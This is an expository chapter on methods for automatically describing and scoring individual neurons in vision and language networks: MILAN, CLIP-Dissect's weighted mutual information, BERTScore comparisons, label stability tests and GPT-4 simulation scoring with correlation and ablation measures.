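Network Dissection uses IoU both to choose a description and to judge it. Two later methods use a different score for each step. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short phrase for each unit of an image network. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced a method of the same name, which picks a word from a list. Both methods choose a description with a form of mutual information and then judge it by its similarity to a reference text. MILAN's reference is what people wrote about the same unit, and CLIP-Dissect's is the name of the class that an output neuron stands for.

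### Pointwise mutual information

Let E be the set of image regions that activate a unit most strongly, and d a candidate description. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability of the description given these regions, and p(d) is its probability without them. PMI is high when the regions make the description much more likely than usual. A phrase such as "objects" fits almost any set of regions, so its p(d | E) is high, but its p(d) is also high, and the subtraction removes most of its advantage.

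The weighted form has a constant λ that controls how much the second term counts:

wpmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

With λ = 0, the most likely description scores highest, and with λ = 1, the score is ordinary PMI. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so subtracting it raises every description's score, and raises it most for rare phrases. Both methods take the idea from *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020), which re-ranked machine-written captions by mutual information to make them less generic.

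Suppose a unit is active on dogs' noses, and there are three candidate descriptions. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Description | Probability given the regions | Probability in general | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.20 | 0.10 | **−1.61** | −1.15 | 0.69 |
| dog noses | 0.10 | 0.001 | −2.30 | **−0.92** | 4.61 |
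| spaniel noses | 0.01 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | −2.30 | **6.91** |

The highest-scoring description changes with λ. "Dog noses" scores higher than "animals" once λ passes 0.15, and "spaniel noses" scores higher than both once λ passes 0.5, although its probability given the regions is only 1 per cent. A large λ also makes the choice depend heavily on p(d), which is hard to estimate for rare phrases. If the estimate for "spaniel noses" is ten times too low, its score at λ = 1 is 2.3 too high, which is its whole lead over "dog noses". At λ = 0.2 the same error adds only 0.46.

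Weighted PMI has a simple relation to recall and precision if we read the probabilities in a particular way. Let p(d | E) be the share of active inputs that the description fits, and p(d) the share of all inputs that it fits. Then p(d | E) is recall. By Bayes' rule, p(d | E) / p(d) is precision divided by the share of inputs on which the unit is active, and that share is the same for every description of the unit. It follows that

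wpmi = (1 − λ) log recall + λ log precision + a constant.

So λ = 0 ranks descriptions by recall, λ = 1 ranks them by precision, and values in between balance the two. For the "pets" neuron with its six photographs, "pet" scores highest at every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 it ties with "animal", and at λ = 1 it ties with "dog" and "cat".

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect only approximate this balance, because MILAN estimates p(d) from how often people write a phrase, and CLIP-Dissect estimates it from how well a word suits the other neurons in the layer. The second term discourages broad descriptions but doesn't measure precision, since neither method checks for inputs that fit the description but leave the unit inactive. The sanity tests by Oikarinen and colleagues were inconclusive about this term.

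### How MILAN estimates the two terms

Hernandez and colleagues first collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks. Four were image classifiers and two were image generators. Three of these six were trained on ImageNet and three on photographs of places. The seventh was DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. For each unit, they took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was above its 99th percentile. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then described the highlighted regions in one sentence each. The dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, contains about 60,000 descriptions.

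Two models trained on this dataset estimate the probabilities. An image-captioning model, altered to take 15 images with highlighted regions instead of one image, estimates p(d | E). A small language model trained only on the text of the annotations estimates p(d). A phrase that annotators often write about units therefore counts as common, even if it is rare in ordinary English.

Full PMI produced clumsy phrases because the second term also penalises ordinary words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore set λ to 0.2. They also apply the formula only to the 50 candidates returned by a beam search through the captioning model, so a rare phrase that does not suit the regions is seldom considered.

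*Beyond Top Activations* lists MILAN as the earliest of a group of methods that describe only a neuron's most highly activating inputs. Hernandez and colleagues accept that the regions of an input that activate a neuron most do not fully characterise what it does, but they rely on earlier work that used such regions to find neurons that trigger a prediction or a network's weak points.

### How CLIP-Dissect computes them

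CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect uses it to judge how well every word in a list suits every probing image. The calculation needs no further training:

1. Build a matrix P with a row for each image and a column for each word. Entry Pᵢⱼ is the inner product of the vectors for image i and word j.
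2. Run the network under study on the same images and record the neuron's mean activation on each. Call the set of images with the highest values B.
3. Turn each row of P into probabilities p(t | xᵢ) with a softmax, which multiplies the entries by a constant a, exponentiates them and divides by their sum.
4. Multiply the probabilities of word t over all images in B to get p(t | B). Do the same for every neuron in the layer and average the results to get p(t).
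5. Give the neuron the word with the highest wpmi.

CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled images, and its word list can come from any text. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used 20,000 common English words. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection.

p(t) is an average over the layer, so a word counts as generic if it fits the top images of many neurons in that layer. The same neuron could therefore get a different label if researchers analysed it with a different group of neurons.

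In this basic version, an image is either in B or outside it, and one image that CLIP finds unlike the word can ruin the whole product. Oikarinen and Weng also point out that nobody knows in advance how many images belong in B, and that the right number may vary between neurons. Their soft version, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability q of belonging. The image's factor in the product changes from p(t | x) to

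1 − q + q × p(t | x).

They let q fall in equal steps from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to zero for all others.

This limits how much any one image can lower the score, since the factor never drops below 1 − q. If CLIP gives a word a probability of one in a million for some image in B, the basic score falls by 13.8. The soft score falls by 6.2 if this is the top image and by 3.5 if it is the hundredth. It also gives more weight to images near the top. Raising p(t | x) from 0 to 0.001 adds 0.40 to the soft score at the top image, but only 0.03 at the hundredth.

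### Comparing MILAN's phrases with human ones

To judge MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues compared its phrases with the annotators' descriptions using BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, had developed this measure for translations and captions, because counting shared words penalises a good paraphrase. A language model turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then computes

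- R, the average over the reference's tokens of the highest cosine similarity to any token in the candidate;
- P, the average over the candidate's tokens of the highest cosine similarity to any token in the reference;
- F, the harmonic mean of R and P, as in the F1 score.

R and P are called recall and precision, but here they measure matches between words, not activations. Leaving out part of the reference lowers R, and adding unrelated words lowers P. Because the cosines fall within a narrow range, Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each value to (value − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average for randomly paired sentences. This leaves the ranking unchanged. The MILAN results go as low as 0.01, so they are presumably rescaled, in which case zero is about what two unrelated sentences would score.

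In the main comparison, Hernandez and colleagues described the units of each network with a version of MILAN trained on the annotations of the other six. The last column below comes from a separate measurement of how well the annotators agreed with each other.

| Network left out | Compositional formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
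| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The captioning model alone corresponds to λ = 0, so the difference between its column and MILAN's shows the effect of the second term. The gain is 0.01 to 0.08, which supports using mutual information.

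The comparison with the older methods is harder to interpret. MILAN was trained on the same kind of text that serves as the reference and Network Dissection was not, so part of MILAN's lead may come from writing in the annotators' style. The formulas score almost zero, even though such formulas nearly always have a higher IoU than single labels. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to a smaller vocabulary and to the length of the formulas, which lowers the precision of their words. The formulas also join concepts with AND and OR, so they look little like the sentences BERTScore was made for.

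The most surprising scores are in the last column, where MILAN's descriptions match the annotators' better than the annotators' match each other, and one-word labels from Network Dissection do about as well as a second person's descriptions. This doesn't mean that MILAN describes units better than people do, because a short phrase in typical wording can be closer to each annotator's description than those descriptions are to one another. MILAN's phrases average 2.7 words against 4.5 for the annotators, and use about 1,000 different words against 4,600. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", which share hardly any words but could all be fair accounts of the same 15 images. Having three human texts to match may also raise the score.

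### Thirteen generalisation tests and a margin of 0.001

Hernandez and colleagues also ran 13 tests of whether MILAN works on units outside its training data. In six, they trained it on 90 per cent of a network's annotated units and tested it on the rest. In the other seven, they trained it on one architecture, image collection or task and tested it on another.

In *DeViL*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) repeated all 13 with two other systems, their own and ClipCap, an earlier captioning system. DeViL turns image features into a prompt for an existing language model, and ClipCap works similarly.

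| Training data | Test data | MILAN | ClipCap | DeViL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | same network | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| AlexNet, places | same network | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | same network | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152, places | same network | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | same network | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| BigGAN, places | same network | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
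| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| convolutional networks | vision transformer | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet networks | places networks | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| places networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| classifiers | image generators | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| image generators | classifiers | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| **Mean** | | **0.362** | **0.381** | **0.382** |

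MILAN averages about 0.42 on new units of familiar networks and 0.32 on the seven transfers, so it loses some accuracy on unfamiliar networks but keeps most of it. Some of its mistakes are close to the right answer, such as "athletes" for a unit that a person had described as "the crowd". It also described a unit that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes".

DeViL has a small but fairly consistent lead over MILAN, scoring higher in 11 of the 13 tests. Compared with ClipCap, it scores higher in five tests, lower in four and the same in four, so the 0.001 difference between their means is no reason to prefer either. Dani and colleagues reply that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking, and that other caption measures separate the two systems more clearly. For example, CIDEr, which compares weighted word sequences, is 33.7 for DeViL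 and 25.1 for ClipCap. This gap is large, but CIDEr rewards matching the annotators' exact wording even more than BERTScore does.

The evidence that BERTScore ranks systems reliably comes mainly from machine translation. When Zhang and colleagues averaged it over whole test sets, it correlated with human judgements of the systems at above 0.95 for most language pairs. The test sets contained full sentences, which give the language model much more context than a phrase of two or three words.

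A more basic limit is that BERTScore does not use the activation vector. The unit influences the score only through the 15 images that the annotators saw. A description could match the annotators' descriptions word for word and still be wrong about how the unit responds to all other inputs.

Hernandez and colleagues present these tests as a sanity check on the models inside MILAN. They think the important test is whether the descriptions help people to do something. They trained a ResNet-18 on images from ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the images. On test images where the written names were mostly wrong, its accuracy was 58.8 per cent. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units, starting with those the network needed least on normal images, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.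 Choosing from all units by the same rule raised it by less than one point. This is better evidence than BERTScore that the descriptions are about the units, though it tests only one broad kind of description.

### Class names as the right answer

Oikarinen and Weng wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. Each of the 1,000 neurons in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier gives the score for one class, so they treated the class name as the neuron's correct description. They argue that this name captures what the neuron does, whereas human raters usually see only a few of the images that activate it most.

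CLIP-Dissect scores neuron labels with two measures. Label accuracy is the share of neurons that get exactly the right class name, which makes sense only if the word list contains that name. The other measure is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the chosen label and the class name, computed once with CLIP's text network and once with a separate sentence encoder called mpnet. The table gives results for the final layer of ResNet-50.

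| Method | Probing images | Vocabulary | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | free text | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |
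| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.73 | 0.37 |

CLIP-Dissect beats both older methods whichever vocabulary it uses, but the choice of vocabulary matters more than the choice of method. With the same neurons, images and formula, its mpnet cosine rises from 0.42 to 0.97 when the list changes from 3,000 common words to the class names. The ranking of the two older methods depends on which model computes the cosine. MILAN scores higher with CLIP, and Network Dissection scores higher with mpnet.

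The last ImageNet row also shows that a wrong label can have a high cosine. With the class names as the list, CLIP-Dissect labelled 950 of the 1,000 neurons correctly. A correct label is identical to the class name and has a cosine of 1, so the 50 wrong labels must average about 0.80 by CLIP's cosine and 0.49 by mpnet's to give the reported means. By CLIP's cosine, these wrong labels score as well on average as descriptions from the list of 20,000 words. Some of the 50 are probably close relatives of the right class, because ImageNet has 118 classes for dog breeds. But output neurons are trained to distinguish between breeds, so a test should count a similar breed as an error.

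Accuracy does not have this problem, and it allows a fairer comparison. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, using only the 267 output neurons whose class names occur in Broden. Both methods had Broden's images and vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect named 155 neurons correctly and Network Dissection 117, although only Network Dissection could use the human labels on the images.

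Oikarinen and Weng also used label accuracy to choose CLIP-Dissect's formula. They compared four ways of matching a neuron to a word on ResNet-50's final layer, each with four sets of probing images. SoftWPMI had the highest average accuracy, at 77 per cent, and plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP's values had the lowest, at 10 per cent. A formula that compares the order of the images by activation with their order by CLIP reached 68 per cent. WPMI reached 61 per cent but had a slightly higher mpnet cosine than the order-based formula, 0.45 against 0.43. Oikarinen and Weng think plain cosine does badly because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. But testing a description on inputs in general requires those images.

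The settings for WPMI were chosen the same way. In their appendix, Oikarinen and Weng report that they chose a = 2, λ = 0.6 and the top 28 images because these values described the final-layer neurons of ResNet-50 best. WPMI's results on that layer are therefore somewhat inflated, although it still did worse than SoftWPMI. A larger concern is that the settings may not suit other neurons. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so the top 28 images for a good output neuron can all show one class. A hidden neuron that responds to several things, or to something with only ten examples, may need a different number of images.

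CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron correctly even when the dataset has no images of the neuron's concept, but such labels are hard to check. Using images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it named the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. No image in the dataset fits these descriptions, so precision is undefined and recall is zero. We know the labels are right only because the neurons are in the final layer. For a hidden neuron, nobody could tell such a label from a mistake without new images, which methods such as CoSy generate.

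### From output neurons to hidden ones

Most people who use these methods want to describe hidden neurons, which are not assigned a class in training. An output neuron is probably an easy case. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how quickly several scores settle as the number of images grows. One of them, AUC, is the probability that an input that fits the description activates the neuron more than an input that does not. AUC settled much faster for ResNet-50's output neurons than for simulated neurons, and they suspect this is because output neurons separate their classes unusually well. They did not test this, but it agrees with what Oikarinen and Weng found in hidden layers.

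For each of 500 hidden neurons in two networks, two evaluators looked at the ten top images and scored the CLIP-Dissect label 1, 0.5 or 0. The average score was 0.655, and 0.41 in the worst layer. The evaluators agreed on 68 per cent of the labels. In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, against 2.61 for words drawn at random from the list. The labels are clearly better than random words but fall far short of the 95 per cent accuracy on output neurons, even though the raters saw only top images and had no precise answer to match.

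Labels fit less well when images are sampled from a wider range of activations. When Oikarinen and Weng drew images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations, the labels of the most interpretable neurons usually fitted. In the top 1 and 5 per cent, many images were only loosely related to the label. They point out that the dataset has few images for each specific concept, which partly explains this. In ImageNet's validation set, for instance, the top 1 per cent is 500 images, but each class has only 50. The images in that range can't all show one class, but a label such as "bus" still doesn't describe the other 450.

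The CLIP-Dissect paper also includes an automatic test on the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. For each image, the test selects the hidden neuron that contributed most to the predicted class. The guess is then the class whose name is most similar to that neuron's description. It was right for 10.3 per cent of images with CLIP-Dissect, 3.4 per cent with Network Dissection and 2.3 per cent with MILAN. Random guessing would be right for 0.1 per cent. This test uses hidden neurons and their effect on the output, but it again rewards descriptions that resemble class names, so a correct description of a neuron for wheels or fur would often count as a failure.

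The score used to select a label also partly indicates the label's quality. Oikarinen and Weng set a cut-off of 0.16 on SoftWPMI so that labels above it had an average human rating of at least 0.75. Labels below it averaged 0.53. About 70 per cent of neurons in ResNet-18 and 78 per cent in ResNet-50 passed. Because every neuron gets a label, even when no clear one exists, *From Colors to Classes* (2025) also uses a threshold in its study of vision transformers and adapts it to each layer.

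### Whether the same label comes back

Yan and colleagues tested whether a neuron keeps its label when the probing images change slightly, which neither original paper had measured. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling images with replacement, and ran CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on each. Both methods used Broden's images and vocabulary. The table gives the share of runs that produced a neuron's most frequent label and, in brackets, the number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

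| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.1) | 51.2% (5.9) | 53.7% (5.6) |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% (2.1) | 91.3% (1.3) | 27.8% (7.0) |

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label for a neuron appears in only about half of the runs. Many of the alternatives may be near-synonyms, which would make the instability less serious. Yan and colleagues also found that CLIP-Dissect tends towards abstract words, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", while Network Dissection tends towards concrete ones. One ResNet-50 neuron was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on the size of the dataset, which ranged from 100 to 50,000 images.

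They suggest that Network Dissection is steadier on ResNet-50 because it uses the position of the activation within the image, but its result on ConvNeXt-Base means this can't be the full explanation. Stability also doesn't prove accuracy, since a method that labeled every neuron "brown" would be perfectly stable. They propose reporting a set of likely labels for each neuron instead of a single one. They can put a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the best label under certain assumptions, one of which is that the best label scores higher than every other label by a definite margin.

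Examples in *LINE* (2026), which introduces a newer labelling method, suggest that this margin can be very small. The examples compare labels for individual neurons of ViT-B/16 by AUC. CLIP-Dissect's labels range from 0.60 for "axle" to a perfect 1.00 for "figs". For the neuron that CLIP-Dissect labels "figs", however, LINE's label is "killer whale", with an AUC of 0.95. If both values are right, the neuron responds strongly to two unrelated things, and either label alone is incomplete.

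## Simulation scoring: predicting activations from the description

The tests of MILAN and CLIP-Dissect compare a description with a reference text. Simulation scoring instead measures how well a reader who has only the description can predict the unit's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, with GPT-4 as the reader. The two lists have one entry per token, and the concept vector consists of GPT-4's graded predictions.

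### The procedure

The method involves three models. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes the description, and the simulator predicts activations from it. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both of these tasks. For each neuron, they did the following:

1. Run the subject model on 50,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each, and keep the 20 excerpts on which the neuron's activation peaks highest.
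2. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0. Show the explainer some of the top excerpts with these numbers, and have it write a short description.
3. Give the simulator the description and a set of test excerpts without their activations. For every token, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the expected value, which is the sum of the numbers weighted by their probabilities.
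4. Put the tokens of all test excerpts together and compute the Pearson correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

The standard test set has five top excerpts that the explainer has not seen and five random ones. Published summaries differ on how many excerpts the explainer sees. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give 20, and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives five. Five fits the rest of the procedure better, since some of the 20 top excerpts must be kept for the test.

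Computing one correlation over all ten excerpts differs from averaging ten separate correlations. If a neuron is inactive throughout a random excerpt, its activations there are constant, so the correlation for that excerpt alone is undefined. The excerpt still counts in the pooled calculation, because any activation the simulator wrongly predicts there lowers the score.

The simulator handles a whole excerpt in one prompt. The prompt lists the tokens with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, and software reads the probabilities the simulator assigns to the numbers at each of these positions. For 307,200 neurons with ten excerpts each, this takes about 3 million prompts, while a separate prompt for every token would take nearly 200 million. The prompt also contains worked examples for other neurons and a note that most activations will be 0, so the simulator has a sensible default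 even when the description is useless.

### A six-token example

As an invented example, suppose a neuron's description is "words about winter weather" and the test text is "Snow fell all night and froze". For "fell", the simulator predicts an activation of 0 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.1. The expected value is (0.4 × 0) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 6) = 2.

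| | Snow | fell | all | night | and | froze | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Simulated activation | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

If we subtract each list's mean, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, we get 20. The squared deviations add up to 8 for the real activations and 54 for the simulated ones. The correlation is therefore 20 / √(8 × 54), or 0.96.

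Correlation doesn't depend on the offset or scale of the activations. Doubling every simulated activation, or adding 5 to each, leaves the score at 0.96, because the formula subtracts each list's mean and divides by its spread. The method needs this property because the description "words about winter weather" doesn't indicate whether the neuron's activations peak at 3 or at 30.

Explained variance is less forgiving. It compares the squared prediction errors with the spread of the real activations:

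explained variance = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²,

where sᵢ is the simulated activation. In the example, the squared errors add up to 46, so explained variance is 1 − 46/8 = −4.75. By this measure, the simulation is much worse than predicting the mean activation of 1 for every token, which would score 0. The simulated values have the right pattern but are too large. If we first fit the slope and offset that best map them onto the real scale, explained variance rises to 0.93, which is the square of the correlation.

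The squared correlation is the maximum share of the variance in a neuron's activations on the test tokens that the simulation can account for. This maximum is 64 per cent for a correlation of 0.8 and about 2 per cent for a correlation of 0.15.

### Top-and-random sampling

Random text alone makes a poor test because most units are rarely active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens in total, so they have only about a 3 per cent chance of including an active one. Without an active token, the correlation can't be computed. Adding the top excerpts guarantees some activity.

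Atkinson and Feucht mention another reason for using top excerpts. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and there may be no short description that covers everything such a neuron does. Scores on top excerpts show how well the method would work if that problem were solved. They also support a narrower claim, which concerns only the neuron's top-activating behaviour. OpenAI's summary of the study interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of that behaviour.

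The random excerpts are there to penalise descriptions that are too broad, but five of them do this only weakly. If activations and predictions are both simply 0 or 1, and both are rare, the correlation is approximately

r ≈ √(precision × recall).

In the earlier example, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If this happens once in each of the five top excerpts, the description "the word 'stop'" correctly predicts all five activations. It will probably score 1, because the 640 tokens are unlikely to contain another "stop". In a large sample of ordinary text, where perhaps one "stop" in 20 follows either of these words, its precision would be 0.05 and the correlation about 0.22.

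Bills and colleagues knew of this problem, and they credit their teammate Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. EleutherAI also calls simulation scoring biased towards recall. The approximation above treats precision and recall alike, so the bias must come mainly from the choice of excerpts rather than from correlation itself. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that correlation fails one of their sanity tests when they compute it on top-and-random samples.

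### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Just over 1,000 of OpenAI's 307,200 published descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority score poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was 0.151 and that the most common scores in most layers were close to 0.

Descriptions of neurons in later layers scored worse on average. Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as quite low outside the top-and-random setting and more encouraging within it. Bills and colleagues also compared the descriptions with a baseline, a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. The table ignores context, so a description that predicts activations no better than the table has not captured anything about how context affects the neuron.

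Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for possible counterexamples to its own description and revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainers also scored higher, though Atkinson and Feucht call the improvement slow. Training the subject model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, also raised scores.

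OpenAI reports that most neurons with high-scoring descriptions are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 could not explain many interesting neurons. High-scoring descriptions can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that even the most confident descriptions were often wrong about when the neuron is active.

Because GPT-4 both writes and reads the descriptions, a description could score well through an association that GPT-4 recognises but a person would not. To check for this, Bills and colleagues asked people which descriptions they preferred, and people preferred the ones that scored well. Such associations are therefore unlikely to be a general explanation of high scores. But people who judge a description by looking at a neuron's strongest activations are as likely as GPT-4 to miss that the description is too broad.

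The team also built a test from "neuron puzzles", artificial neurons whose correct descriptions are known, and had a colleague solve them as a human baseline. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) later used the puzzles to compare explainer prompts by measuring how similar each generated description was to the correct one. For real neurons, it used OpenAI's published descriptions as the reference, mostly those with high simulation scores, on the grounds that these would be highly accurate. That comparison therefore depends on how reliable the scores are. Choi and colleagues, who count 19 puzzles, use them as worked examples for their explainer.

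### Ablation scoring

Correlation gives every token the same weight, whether or not the neuron affects the model's output there. Ablation scoring instead measures how much the simulator's errors matter to the subject model. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compares the model's predictions for the next token before and after:

ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))].

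Here m(x) denotes the model's output probabilities on text x. m(x, n = s(x)) is the output when neuron n's activations are set to the simulated ones, and m(x, n = μ) is the output when they are set to the neuron's mean activation μ on every token. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. E averages over texts, and the divergence for each text is an average over its tokens.

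A perfect simulation scores 1. A simulation that disturbs the output as much as the constant μ does scores 0, and one that disturbs it more scores below 0. For instance, if the simulated activations cause an average divergence of 0.002 and the mean activation causes 0.008, the score is 0.75. The simulated values have to go back into the model, so their scale and offset matter, and they must first be converted to the neuron's real range.

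Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the study's gold standard, but it is resource-intensive, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

Ablation scoring intervenes on the model, but it does not show that the description explains the neuron's effect, because the simulator still predicts activity from the input text. The description "full stops" could get an ablation score of 1 for a neuron that is active on full stops, even though it leaves out what the neuron does there. OpenAI gives almost the same example in its list of limitations, where a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or might count sentences.

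OpenAI concedes other limits. Some neurons may be too complicated for a short description, or may represent concepts that people have no words for. The method describes when a neuron is active but not the mechanism that activates it. Because a description captures only a correlation, even a high-scoring description could fail badly on text unlike the test excerpts. The procedure also takes a lot of computing power.

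### Rank correlation and other subject models

Anthropic's interpretability team applied simulation to SAE features in 2023 and 2024, using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before computing the correlation. In the six-token example, the rank correlation is 0.91. If the real activation on "Snow" were 30 instead of 3, the ordinary correlation would drop from 0.96 to 0.78, because the simulated peak would be far too flat. The rank correlation would stay at 0.91, because "Snow" would still rank highest.

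Rank correlation can be modest for a sparse unit even when the description is perfect. All the silent tokens share one rank, but a simulator that outputs expected values will usually give each of them a slightly different number. If a unit is active on a share p of the tokens and the simulator orders the active ones perfectly but the silent ones arbitrarily, the rank correlation is about √(1 − (1 − p)³), which is 0.52 when 10 per cent of the tokens are active and 0.94 when half are. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the test sets have similar shares of active tokens.

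*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) extended simulation to image networks. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts and uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, as the simulator to estimate whether each concept is present in an image. This is closer to how people use concepts than guessing an activation directly. The study scores the result by correlation or ablation.

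*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that take both images and text. It uses one simulator to predict a neuron's activations on image tokens and another for text tokens, so each description gets two scores. *NeuronScope* (2026), which aims to describe polysemantic neurons, still uses the Pearson correlation on held-out text.

The largest later application is by Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce, who described all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original method, which prompts a large model, was too slow for this and requires token probabilities, which most commercial models do not provide. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to output activations directly from a description and a text. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions, using the highest-scoring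 ones from an earlier round as training data.

Activations in Llama can be negative, so each neuron received separate descriptions for its strongest positive and strongest negative activations. For each sign, the explainer wrote 25 candidates and the simulator picked the best. The test set had 20 top excerpts and five random ones. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

Most layers had typical scores of about 0.5 or more, much higher than for GPT-2 XL. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the subject model, the explainer, the simulator and the mix of excerpts all changed. Average scores also followed a different pattern across layers, falling up to layer 11 and then rising.

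### What a low score can mean

A description may score 0.15 because it is poor, because the simulator failed to use a good description, or because the unit has no short description. The score alone does not show which explanation is right, but changing one part of the procedure while keeping the rest the same can help distinguish them.

A poor description can give the same neuron a much lower score. Choi and colleagues list five candidate descriptions for one Llama neuron. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, three others scored between 0.04 and 0.28, and a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Someone who saw only the lowest-scoring one might have concluded that the neuron was uninterpretable. Over many neurons, the average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates, quickly at first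 and then more slowly.

Changing only the simulator also shifts the scores considerably. Choi and colleagues used two simulators to score automatic descriptions and a human expert's descriptions of the same 100 neurons. One was their trained model, and the other was a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, that they prompted the way Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4.

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
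|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 |

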